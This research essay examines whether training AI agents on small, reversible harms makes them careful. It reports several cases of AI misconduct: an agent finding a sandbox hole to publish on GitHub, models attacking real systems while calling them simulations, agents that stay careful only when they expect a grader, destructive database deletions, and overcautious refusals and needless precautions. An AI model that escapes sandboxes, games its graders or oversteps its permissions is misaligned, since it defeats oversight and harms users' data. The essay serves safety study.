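Rewinding without notes was worse than not rewinding at all, presumably because the agent forgot the mistake and repeated it. Restoring the context but not the files was worse still, since the agent then worked on a damaged disk without knowing how the damage happened.

One AgentRewind case resembles the accidents in this field. An agent running on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library and list a set of test files, six of them deliberately broken, without changing any. It ran the listing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six broken files with valid ones. An agent that could not rewind made new broken files, but their contents did not match the originals. Another, which could only start over, lost its repairs each time and did not succeed in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned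 to the moment before the listing, with its repairs intact and a note that the setting was destructive. It then used the correct setting and finished the job.

The agent here learned from a single example of reversible damage, much as proposed. But both systems were evaluated on completed tasks rather than harm, and neither changed the model's weights. Unless someone saves the notes, the next agent can run the same program with the same wrong setting. Zhuang and colleagues also restore only files in the working folder, so they can't undo a request to an outside service.

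### Rules that drop out of long tasks

Notes and instructions work only while the agent can read them. A long task produces more text than a model can use well, so agents compress it. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual method, compaction, in which the agent pauses, a language model writes a summary, and the summary replaces the original text. Anthropic recommends compaction after 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks.

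When compaction replaces an agent's context with a summary, the summary can keep the technical details but omit the instruction never to touch the production database. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that compaction can silently delete safety rules, and that an attacker can plant text that makes the deletion more likely. It also describes a slower problem, in which the rule stays in the context but the model follows it less as the conversation grows. Repeating the rule may help with the slower problem, but after a deletion the rule may no longer be available to repeat. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that in real sessions, much of the context consists of user instructions that exist nowhere else.

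Caution trained into a model's weights survives compaction, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released without the standing instructions of earlier models, scored slightly lower than its predecessor at leaving users' work intact. Developers can also train models to remember instructions better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused access to it after several incidents. In one, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and published them on GitHub. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long episodes, and that the model stayed aligned for longer after training for this.

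OpenAI gives no numbers for this result. It also added new tests and a monitor that reviews whole sessions, so the improvement after access resumed could have several causes. In a replay of earlier incidents with the new safeguards on, the model tried to clear some stuck searches with a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it could run, and OpenAI rated the incident low in severity.

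### Deletion habits that pass from one model to another

Developers often train a smaller, cheaper model on records of what a larger one did, a process called distillation. Caution or carelessness in the larger model's weights can then pass to the smaller one, even when the records show no sign of it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a "teacher" model on 150 tasks where the right answer was to delete something. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as listing folders or writing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove", "wipe" or "clean", and trained a "student" model on the rest.

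They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks. In one, for example, it could delete a suspicious file or do something milder, such as archiving it. In a second test, the student could look things up before acting, and its actions took effect. The table compares the student with the original model and with students of two other teachers.

| Model | First choice is destructive, single plan | Episodes ending in permanent loss |
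|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on unrelated tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of a teacher trained to delete | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The second row shows that part of the effect in the single-plan test is unrelated to deletion. The teachers' plans were short, and students that imitated them committed to one action immediately. That part disappeared when the students could investigate first, but the habit learned from the deleting teacher remained. The size of that habit varied a lot, with destructive choices making up 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the total in three repetitions of the single-plan test.

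A language model checked 1,200 filtered plans for any hint of deletion and found only one plan with such a hint. Removing that plan didn't reduce the effect. Dang and colleagues couldn't determine what passes the habit to the student. One possibility is the filter, which discarded many of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the other teachers', so the mix of remaining tasks may have given the student a clue.

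When the task explicitly forbade destruction, the students destroyed something in 0% to 3% of cases in nearly every test. The destructive habit appeared when the instructions left the choice open, as they did at PocketOS.

A preference for reversible actions also passes from teacher to student. On tasks where deletion was the right answer, the student of a teacher with this preference was overcautious, choosing a reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1% for the original model. The student may simply have imitated the teacher's plans, because the filter had left reversible actions in them.

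*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found something similar with a larger model and a different harm. Training on tool-use records raised the model's rate of leaking information in simulations from 4.6% to about 24%, whether or not the researchers had filtered out the harmful actions. Records that were harmless from the start raised it to 15.5%, so some of the increase came from training on tool use itself.

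Training on mild harm produces many such records, because the agent has to be careless at first for the penalty to work. On this evidence, if a developer trained another model on the early episodes in which nothing went wrong, that model could pick up the early agent's carelessness. Reading the episodes would not reveal the problem, so the developer would have to test the new model on ambiguous tasks to detect it.

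## Whether small harms teach agents to avoid large ones

Sandbox training could work as intended and still leave an agent unprepared for serious damage. The agent learns from the penalty how harmful an accident is in the sandbox, but a real accident may be a thousand times as harmful.

### The learned price

Suppose an agent can clean up a disk faster by deleting folders without looking inside. The shortcut earns 1 extra point. In 10% of cases the folder contains something the user needs, and the trainer subtracts 5. On average the shortcut is worth

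1 − 0.1 · 5 = 0.5 points,

so training encourages it, and by the trainer's own numbers it should. The agent then starts real work and finds a folder that looks like the others, but losing it would be as bad as losing 5,000 points. The same shortcut is now worth 1 − 0.1 · 5,000 = −499. In the sandbox it pays whenever the risk of damage is below 20%. In real work it pays only when the risk is below 0.02%. The agent has learned to accept a risk a thousand times too high, although nothing went wrong in its training.

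The agent can make this mistake without doing the arithmetic if it has a habit of deleting folders that look like this one. A penalty of 5,000 points for every accident would also be wrong, because the agent would then investigate a package cache as thoroughly as a customer database.

### A penalty that grows with the damage

A defender of the proposal can answer that the trainer should vary the damage. The penalty would depend on things the agent can see before it acts, such as how many files a folder holds, who owns them and whether a backup exists. The agent could then learn what makes the penalty larger.

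Suppose the trainer subtracts 0.5 points per lost file, and someone needs the files in 10% of the folders. The agent can delete a folder immediately. It can check first, which loses it 0.1 points and catches 99% of the folders that someone needs. Or it can ask the user, which loses it 1 point and always gets the right answer. The table shows the average number of points the agent loses with each choice.

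| Files in the folder | Delete immediately | Check first | Ask the user | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | Delete |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 1 | Check |
| 100 | 5 | 0.15 | 1 | Check |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5.1 | 1 | Ask |

If the sandbox has folders of up to 100 files, the agent should learn to delete single files freely and to check larger folders first. The trainer needs tasks with single files as well as tasks with large folders, because if every folder were large, an agent that always checked would get as much reward as one that had learned to look at the size.

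The last row lies outside the training range. An agent that extends its habit of checking to folders of 10,000 files prevents most of the damage, but asking is the better choice at that size. Asking was never worthwhile in the sandbox, so training has taught the agent not to do it. The trainer can add simulated folders of 10,000 files, but some real losses will still be larger than anything in the sandbox.

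An agent trained on small losses will learn to avoid larger ones only if its caution keeps rising past the range it was trained on. The training data can't guarantee this, because a neural network that treats losing 10,000 files like losing 100 fits the data just as well as one that grows more cautious. The training updates also have to preserve the size of the penalty, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would largely erase it. Otherwise a rare, huge loss can't outweigh all the attempts in which asking only lost the agent a point.

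The visible signs must also mean the same thing in real work as in the sandbox. They would have been misleading at PocketOS, where the agent deleted a single volume that belonged to the company it was working for. The volume had backups, but by Crane's account they were stored in the volume itself.

### From $100 to astronomical sums

The closest test of whether caution extends to larger stakes uses gambles instead of files. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) asked whether an AI that turns down small gambles would also turn down a gamble on seizing enormous resources. Developers can safely train only on the small gambles.

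Their target was a formula for how much a sum of x dollars is worth to the agent:

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x).

For an agent with these preferences, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. It values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it prefers a sure $40. It still accepts some gambles, such as a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. By the same formula, a coin flip for any prize is worth at most 100 · ln 2, or about $69. An agent that had learned the whole curve from small gambles would therefore choose a sure $70 over a coin flip for a billion dollars without further training.

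The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with low stakes and then tested it on gambles with astronomical ones, a gap of 98 orders of magnitude. Some of what it learned carried over. The untrained model chose the safe option 2% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and steering, which changes the model's internal activity directly, raised it to 39%.

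This result is encouraging for a penalty that grows with the damage, because it shows that a model can learn a relation at small stakes and apply it to stakes far outside the training range. But the conditions were easy. Every question stated the stakes and probabilities as numbers, which an agent working on a disk isn't given, and the model learned from correct answers instead of from accidents. Even so, the best versions failed to choose the safe option about three times in ten. Zhang and colleagues do not consider that reliable enough for a failsafe.

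Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing the disposition instead of demonstrating it. They wrote a short first-person text with the formula and statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model with this text in its prompt acted as the teacher, and the student learned to respond the same way without the text. The student trained on 960 open-ended situations and never saw the test's format, a menu of options with stated odds.

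The researchers then changed the format of the test, for example by replacing the odds with words like "likely" or by requiring a tool call instead of an answer. On the two Qwen models, the best students chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on demonstrations. On the two Gemma models, the demonstrations worked as well or better. When there was no menu, the models trained on demonstrations often still answered in their old template and put the whole budget on the gamble. An agent that has practiced on one kind of small accident could likewise keep following the form of its exercises where it doesn't fit.

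Dhoot and colleagues also tested whether the caution about money carried over to other stakes. On the Gemma models, it carried over strongly to GPU hours, but more weakly to lives saved and to another user's money. The weaker transfer is a concern here because the losses an agent causes are nearly always someone else's. As a side effect of the training, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

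Without such training, recent models mostly respond to risk by calculating. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game. The newest GPT models switched to the sure payment when it reached almost exactly the gamble's average value. Many leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, also gave surprisingly little weight to the stakes or to legal limits, and treated each scenario as an arithmetic problem. Such a model can respond correctly to a loss of 5,000 if someone tells it the size of the loss. The researchers warn that behavior in lotteries may not predict behavior in agentic work.

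### Whether agents respond to signs of severity

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this with everyday tasks that don't state the potential harm as a number. For each proposed action, ten models chose whether to approve it, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios came in pairs that differed in one respect. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is either to move a thumbnail to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, or to delete it permanently.

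Making an action irreversible lowered approval rates by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes lowered them by 0 to 65 points. These figures are rough because about half of the pairs of cases compared also differed in some other way. When only the pairs without other differences were counted, the drop from higher stakes shrank from 42 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and grew to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

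Current models already respond to some of the signs a trainer would use, though unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human annotators more often than any other model, but its approval rate was the same for both versions in every pair that varied the stakes. It may have been generally careful without distinguishing large losses from small ones, and an evaluation that reports only the average would not show this.

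Every model was also less likely to stop and ask when it carried out the tasks itself with simulated tools. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. This resembles the gap that Cartagena and Teixeira found between refusing in words and acting with tools, and it supports their suggestion to train on actions directly.

### A familiar danger in an unfamiliar place

Agents that learn to avoid a harm in training may not avoid even the same harm in a new setting. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents in small grids with one goal square and one square of lava. The agents learned to perform perfectly in the training grids, but even after training on 1,000 different grids, they walked into the lava in new grids where only the positions had changed.

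Two additions significantly reduced these catastrophes. One was an ensemble of nine separately trained networks, with their estimates averaged so that a single network's mistake mattered less. The other was a blocking classifier, similar to Saunders and colleagues' Blocker but trained on the agent's own recorded catastrophes instead of human decisions. When trained on more than 100 grids, agents with the blocker alone reached the goal less often than ordinary agents, perhaps because the blocker also rejected safe moves.

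Ensembles gave no significant improvement in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over lava. The researchers suspect the reason was the delay between mistake and harm. In the grids, the agent burned one step after its mistake, but in CoinRun it was already in the air when it could no longer avoid the lava. The networks' disagreement still helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead, when an agent might call a human, but it helped less ten steps ahead.

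The failure rates of such small networks are weak evidence of how a language model trained on thousands of accounts of lost databases would behave. For newer models, the evidence on unfamiliar harms is mixed. GPT-6 Astra did well in some hacking exercises and badly in others. No published result isolates the effect of penalizing small accidents of one kind on the number of serious accidents of another.

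### Caution from disagreement

An agent can also become cautious because it can't tell how bad an outcome would be. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021; journal version 2025), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues showed how, using 2,000 neural networks trained to predict rewards from the same experience. Like the networks in Kahn and colleagues' robots, these tend to make different predictions in unfamiliar situations.

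Their method, k-of-N, picks N of these networks at random and evaluates the agent's current policy as if each network's predictions were true. It keeps the k networks under which the policy does worst, improves the policy against those, and repeats with a new random selection. The agent prepares for something close to the worst case when k = 1 and N = 20, and for the average when k = N.

The researchers tested the method on a series of tasks in which the cautious choice was less and less obvious:

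1. The agent earned 1 point for identifying a handwritten digit and 0 for a mistake, or it could take a "help" action that always paid 0.25. The researchers then showed it pictures of clothing. A guess among ten digits is right one time in ten, so help was the better choice. The ordinary agent asked for help with about 2% of the pictures, and the 1-of-20 agent with 89%. With letters, the cautious agent asked 68% of the time, and the letters it didn't ask about tended to look like digits.
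2. There was no help action, but higher digits earned more when right and cost more when wrong. Faced with clothing, the cautious agents moved toward the low digits.
3. Help was available only when the picture included a certain signal, and asking without the signal was the worst possible choice. The cautious agents asked often when they could and never when they couldn't.
4. A simulated car lost points for hitting obstacles, with a larger loss at higher speed. In training, the obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When they appeared on the road, the ordinary agent almost always kept driving at full speed, while the cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer of them.

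The driving task is the closest example of learning from mild harm. The car had hit obstacles in the ditch, and some of the networks predicted that hitting one on the road would be just as bad, while others predicted no loss. The ordinary agent acted on the average prediction, and the cautious agent planned for the loss that some networks predicted.

The same idea could help with folders larger than any in training. Several networks trained on folders of up to 100 files would agree within that range but might differ widely at 10,000. An agent that acted on the worst prediction would ask the user if even one network predicted a large loss.

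The agent still needs enough ordinary experience to know what is safe. When the researchers trained the networks on only 1% of the digits and added some noise to the rewards, choosing a lower k no longer made the agent ask for help, because the networks hadn't learned that asking for help always earned a reward. The planning method also needs a complete table of states and exact knowledge of what each action leads to, neither of which a coding agent has. Disagreement among the networks gives no protection when they are all wrong in the same way, such as when they all mistake a production volume for a staging one.

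### Rare accidents and early accidents

Psychological studies of how people learn about risk from experience suggest two ways that practice with accidents can mislead. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices such as one between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Half of the students read the odds. The other half learned about the options by pressing two buttons and watching the results as often as they liked before making a choice that counted.

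Of those who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by sampling. Over six such problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Later studies found smaller differences. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports an average of about 19 points for choices between a safe option and a risky one.

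Small samples explain much of this. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times in all, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Someone who tries a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 10%. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people neglect a rare outcome less when it is also extreme, but that rarity has the stronger effect. An agent trained on thousands of episodes has a much larger sample than the students had, but it may still never see a harm that happens once in 50,000 episodes.

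Early bad luck has the opposite effect, which Denrell and March (2001) call the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Suppose deleting a certain kind of folder earns 1 point 95% of the time and loses 5 points otherwise, for an average of 0.7 points. If the first attempt goes wrong, the agent may avoid such folders and never find out that they are usually safe to delete. An agent that starts with good luck keeps deleting them and eventually learns the true risk. Too much caution therefore tends to last longer than too much optimism, because the agent stops collecting the evidence that would correct it.

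Training on small harms can leave an agent too careless about accidents it hasn't had and too cautious about those it had early. A trainer can reduce the carelessness by staging accidents more often, but this makes the excess caution worse. If half the old-looking folders in the sandbox hold the only copy of somebody's files, the agent is right to ask about every one. On a real disk, where perhaps one in a thousand does, its questions would be a nuisance. The sandbox therefore needs many harmless folders that look like the dangerous ones.

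Denrell and March found that slower learning weakens the hot stove effect, because the learner no longer gives up on an option after one bad result. But the learner also stays longer with options that really are bad. This matters little in a sandbox, where the trainer can undo the damage.

Language models may not share the human bias to the same degree. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models either the odds of each option or a list of 20 or 100 past results. Models trained for mathematical reasoning chose similarly in both cases, but conversational models changed their choices considerably. The models read these histories in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how accidents experienced in training affect a model's weights.

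### How to measure overcaution

The simplest measure of overcaution is how often an agent asks for permission or refuses when a user would have wanted it to go ahead. In DelegationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 55% of the cases where most annotators would have stopped it, and held back in 19% of those where they would have let it act. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the figures were 20% and 29%. GPT-OSS-20B made both errors more often than Sol, at 59% and 26%, so the same model can act too freely in some cases and hold back too much in others. The annotators were three computer science students who often disagreed, and how often an agent should ask is partly a matter of taste.

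Besides asking for permission too often, an overcautious agent can waste time on unnecessary backups, repeated tests and protective code. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 200 pairs of coding tasks in *ParanoiaEval* to count such work. In one task of each pair, a fact in the instructions or the code makes a precaution unnecessary. For example, the user may already have decided that certain data can be deleted, or an automatic system may run the full tests anyway. The other task removes or reverses that fact.

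Eight models running in Claude Code and Codex took unnecessary precautions in 11% to 59% of runs, depending on the model and the program. Models that completed more tasks weren't better at avoiding these precautions. In a follow-up study, 20 developers rated their satisfaction 1.27 points lower on a five-point scale when an agent had taken unnecessary precautions.

Gambles allow a more exact measure, because the formula sets the right amount of caution. Dhoot and colleagues included offers that an agent should accept, and others close to the point where it should be indifferent. Their largest Gemma student had learned to avoid risk, but it was too cautious on all the offers near that point.

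Agents that take needless precautions can also be careless. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes four agents asked to clean up a folder that held two junk files, two project files and an old backup of login credentials. Three of them deleted the backup. The paper also reports that listing the permitted files in the prompt spoils such a test, because the agent can then match names against the list without working out what the user would mind losing.

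The paired tasks are the most useful of these measures for the mild-harm proposal. A trainer could run both versions before and after the sandbox training. An agent that then makes more backups in both versions has learned to make them habitually, while one that makes more only where someone could lose something has learned when a backup is worth making.

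## What an agent learns when damage is always undone

A rollback restores Ravi's interview recordings after every episode, whatever the agent did to them. The agent never sees the rollback, but it still affects what the policy learns. The only lasting result of a deletion in the sandbox is that the agent loses points, so a policy that protects only the score does as well in training as one that protects the files.

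### When carelessness pays

Suppose an agent cleans up disks by deleting old folders. Looking inside a folder before deleting it takes time worth 0.1 points. One folder in ten holds something the user needs, and the trainer subtracts 0.5 points if the agent deletes it. Over 1,000 folders, an agent that never looks saves time worth 100 points and loses 50 points for the 100 folders it ruins. It ends up 50 points ahead of an agent that always looks, so training encourages the agent not to look.

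A trainer could choose a penalty of 0.5 in good faith, since the damage lasts only until the rollback. This is why the trainer has to set the penalty as if there were no rollback.

The rest of the episode can also make carelessness expensive. Deleting without looking pays as long as

c > p · (F + q · W),

where c is the value of the time saved, p is the chance that someone needs the folder, and F is the penalty for losing it. A later task in the same episode depends on a share q of the ruined folders, and the agent loses W points when that task fails. With W = 1 and no such tasks, the right side is 0.05 and carelessness pays. If half of the ruined folders come up again, the two sides are equal. If all of them do, the right side is 0.15 and the agent does better by looking.

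An undo command changes the calculation again. Suppose the agent loses 0.2 points each time it restores a folder at someone's request, and the grader checks only the final state of the disk. Deleting without looking now loses 0.02 points per folder on average, a fifth of what looking loses. The best policy is to delete every folder and restore the ones people ask for. On a disk without undo, this policy destroys every folder that anyone needed. The simulated taxi with rollback, which had about 110 illegal moves undone per episode, may have learned a similar policy.

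### Careful only when scored

Raising the penalty can make damage reduce the agent's total reward, but it teaches the agent only to avoid damage that is scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known case of an agent trained in a game where the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Both habits earned the same reward, so training could not distinguish them. In a sandbox, protecting the user's files is equally hard to distinguish from protecting whatever the grader checks.

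A language model can also reason about the grader in words. OpenAI calls this metagaming, a term from tabletop games for choosing a move using knowledge from outside the story. It defines the term in its system cards as reasoning about how one will be graded, rewarded or monitored, rather than only about the situation in the prompt. A model can do this without concluding that it is in a test, and its guess about the grader can be wrong.

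Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) give an example in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. A version of the model o3 was told not to use code for its intermediate calculations. It considered using code anyway, then decided against it because whoever was monitoring would see the code run. That reason for obeying would no longer apply if the monitoring stopped.

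OpenAI measures metagaming by having another model read the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it acts. During part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training, the share of responses in alignment tests that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on tests of engineering skill. In one test, the rate rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning did not explain the increase.

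The rest of o3's training, which included alignment training, had mixed effects. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had merely stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

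GPT-5.6 Sol showed slightly more metagaming than GPT-5.5 on the same tests, and impossible coding tasks again produced a lot of it. In training, the rate varied widely between datasets and rose slightly overall. It was extremely low when OpenAI had Sol continue recorded ChatGPT and Codex sessions. In the model's system card, OpenAI warns that metagaming can mislead testers, because good behavior may not reflect real alignment and careless behavior may come from a mistaken belief that the model is only in a toy environment. A trainer who counts deletions in an unconvincing sandbox could therefore overestimate how careless the agent would be on a real computer. If the count later falls, the agent may have learned only that toy environments are scored too.

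In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI distinguishes metagaming from oversight gaming, in which the model acts on its reasoning about graders in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. Astra's metagaming rose slightly during training. In continuations of recorded coding sessions, Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of its attempts, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort, and in 50.6% of Astra's at its maximum effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it had found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

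This slightly weakens one of the better results for penalties, that Astra did not take the forbidden shortcut in the hacking exercises. OpenAI found far more metagaming in those exercises than in the recorded sessions. But Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible, while Sol's also covered how the trap was built. Suspicion of the trap therefore doesn't obviously explain why Astra avoided the shortcut.

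These figures count what models write about graders, and don't show whether an agent deletes carefully when scored and carelessly otherwise. In a sample of OpenAI's own Codex traffic, only about 0.01% of conversations contained confirmed metagaming. But a penalty might not remove the habit from an agent that has it. Suppose an agent is careless whenever it concludes that nobody is scoring it. In training this conclusion is always wrong, and the agent is penalized for acting on it. The update could make the agent more careful in general, or it could make the agent less likely to conclude that it is unscored. Only the first change would have helped PocketOS. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that a model may find it easier to adjust its guess about what earns reward than to learn the intended motive.

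### A live system taken for a test

An agent that treats damage in a test as harmless becomes dangerous when it mistakes a real system for a test, whereas one that is careful only when it expects a grader might at least be safe on systems that resemble its tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. When Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September and now describes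 two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

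The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one decision point, when there were stronger signs of a real system, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. But it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as before. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by that route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

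In one follow-up, the researchers asked the model how likely the target was to be real. It said 5%, then lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2% when they asked why it was going ahead anyway. Neither probability is low enough to justify the action. If damaging a real system is as bad as losing 1,000 finished jobs, a 5% chance of damage means an expected loss of 50 jobs, and a 1% chance means an expected loss of ten, in exchange for one exercise.

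An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it recognized a real company, but in replays of that moment it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but was wrong about what it was allowed to do there, because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

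These cases are extreme, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. But it also found milder versions outside cybersecurity. In simulated coding tasks that the model could not finish without testing the limits of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that the website or program was fake. In one, it paid with a colleague's credit card because it was "in a sandbox anyway". Most such episodes came from computer tasks where the intended solution was missing, and the excuse became less common as training went on. Anthropic did not find a single root cause. Its hypothesis, which bears directly on training with reversible harm, is that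 its models may lean toward concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations.

The mild-harm proposal would add many more simulated episodes and could strengthen this tendency. But it would also penalize the excuse, since an agent that correctly concludes it is in a sandbox and deletes the recordings still loses 2 points. If the penalty is consistent, the agent never gains by believing that nothing is real. It might then learn to be careful whether or not a system seems real, or it might only stop writing the excuse down. No published experiment tests which happens.

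The database that Claude Opus 5 destroyed in July 2026 may belong here too, though the evidence is thinner. Antipov, relying on the developer's Reddit post, reports that the agent had direct access to a personal website's live database. It ran a command that compares versions of a database's structure. The command needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that the tool can empty and rebuild, and the agent gave it the live database instead. The tool reset all 22 tables, and two disappeared completely because the plan it rebuilt from was out of date. The agent then checked the damage, told the developer and took the blame.

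Antipov describes this as mistaking production for a temporary environment, but the messages he quotes were written after the loss and do not show that the agent ever thought the database was a test. The agent may have known which database it was and misunderstood the command. Being more suspicious about simulations would not prevent that mistake, but practice with commands that destroy data as a side effect might.

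### Hiding the rollback

One remedy is to keep the agent from finding out that the trainer will undo the damage. Standard training already does much of this by restoring the disk and the agent's context only between episodes. But trainers can easily overlook the remaining clues, such as clocks that jump backward, logs from earlier episodes, and notes that survive a rollback. They can remove these clues, but they can't remove what the model has read about how developers train AI systems.

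Hiding the rollback from agents is an untested remedy. No published study compares agents trained with hidden rollbacks to agents trained with visible ones on tasks where the damage lasts. The agents would also still have a grader to reason about, and this kind of reasoning increased during o3's training even though the developers were only trying to improve the model's capabilities.

Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by instilling contrasting beliefs in a model. A trainer could adapt this method to test an agent's caution, fine-tuning one copy on documents stating that graders check for lost files and another on documents stating that they don't. If the second copy deleted files more carelessly, the agent's caution would depend on what it believes about graders.

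### More realistic sandboxes

Realistic environments reduce metagaming in tests. Sol showed almost none in the recorded sessions, where a judge model mistook OpenAI's simulation for the original 42% of the time. A perfect imitation would reach 50%. The figure was about the same for Astra, but Astra showed awareness of a test more than three times as often as Sol, so realism that is enough for one model may not be enough for the next. All of this evidence is about measuring behavior, and no one has tested whether training in realistic sandboxes produces more lasting caution than training in crude ones.

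Making simulations more realistic also can't correct an agent that mistakes real systems for simulations. Mythos 5, for example, described the real internet as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". It is safer for an agent that can't tell a sandbox from a live system to treat both as live.

Anthropic has some direct evidence that training can help with this. It built tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around it. It also trained a copy of Mythos 5 from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning, with more alignment tasks of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, biased reasoning averaged about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the copy with the added tasks.

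This is the best-tested remedy here, because both versions came from the same checkpoint. But the scores come from a model grader in a dozen simulated scenarios, and they measure reasoning rather than lost data. The method may also make models overcautious. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of training for the final Mythos 5, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Its employees found the version trained without them much more usable, though that version's training also penalized unnecessary questions. The company no longer thinks the tasks were a major cause of the laziness and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

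### Varying the backups

An agent has no reason to check for a backup if every folder in the sandbox has one, or if none does. A trainer who wants the agent to check has to vary whether folders have backups from episode to episode. These must be backups the user could restore, since the trainer's own snapshot is always there.

Suppose the trainer subtracts 5 points when the agent deletes a needed folder that has no backup, and nothing when there is a backup. As before, someone needs one folder in ten. Looking inside a folder takes time worth 0.1 points, and checking whether it has a backup takes time worth 0.02. The agent can delete immediately, look inside every folder, or check for backups and look inside only the folders that have none. The table shows the average points lost per folder.

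| Share of folders with a backup | Delete immediately | Check for a backup first | Look inside every folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Checking for a backup is the best policy when between 20% and 95% of folders have one. The trainer should also include backups that fail, such as one that is months old or one stored in the volume the agent is about to delete, as Crane reported at PocketOS. Otherwise the agent may learn only to look for a file with "backup" in its name. Folders with and without backups should look alike in every other way, or the agent can learn to tell them apart without checking.

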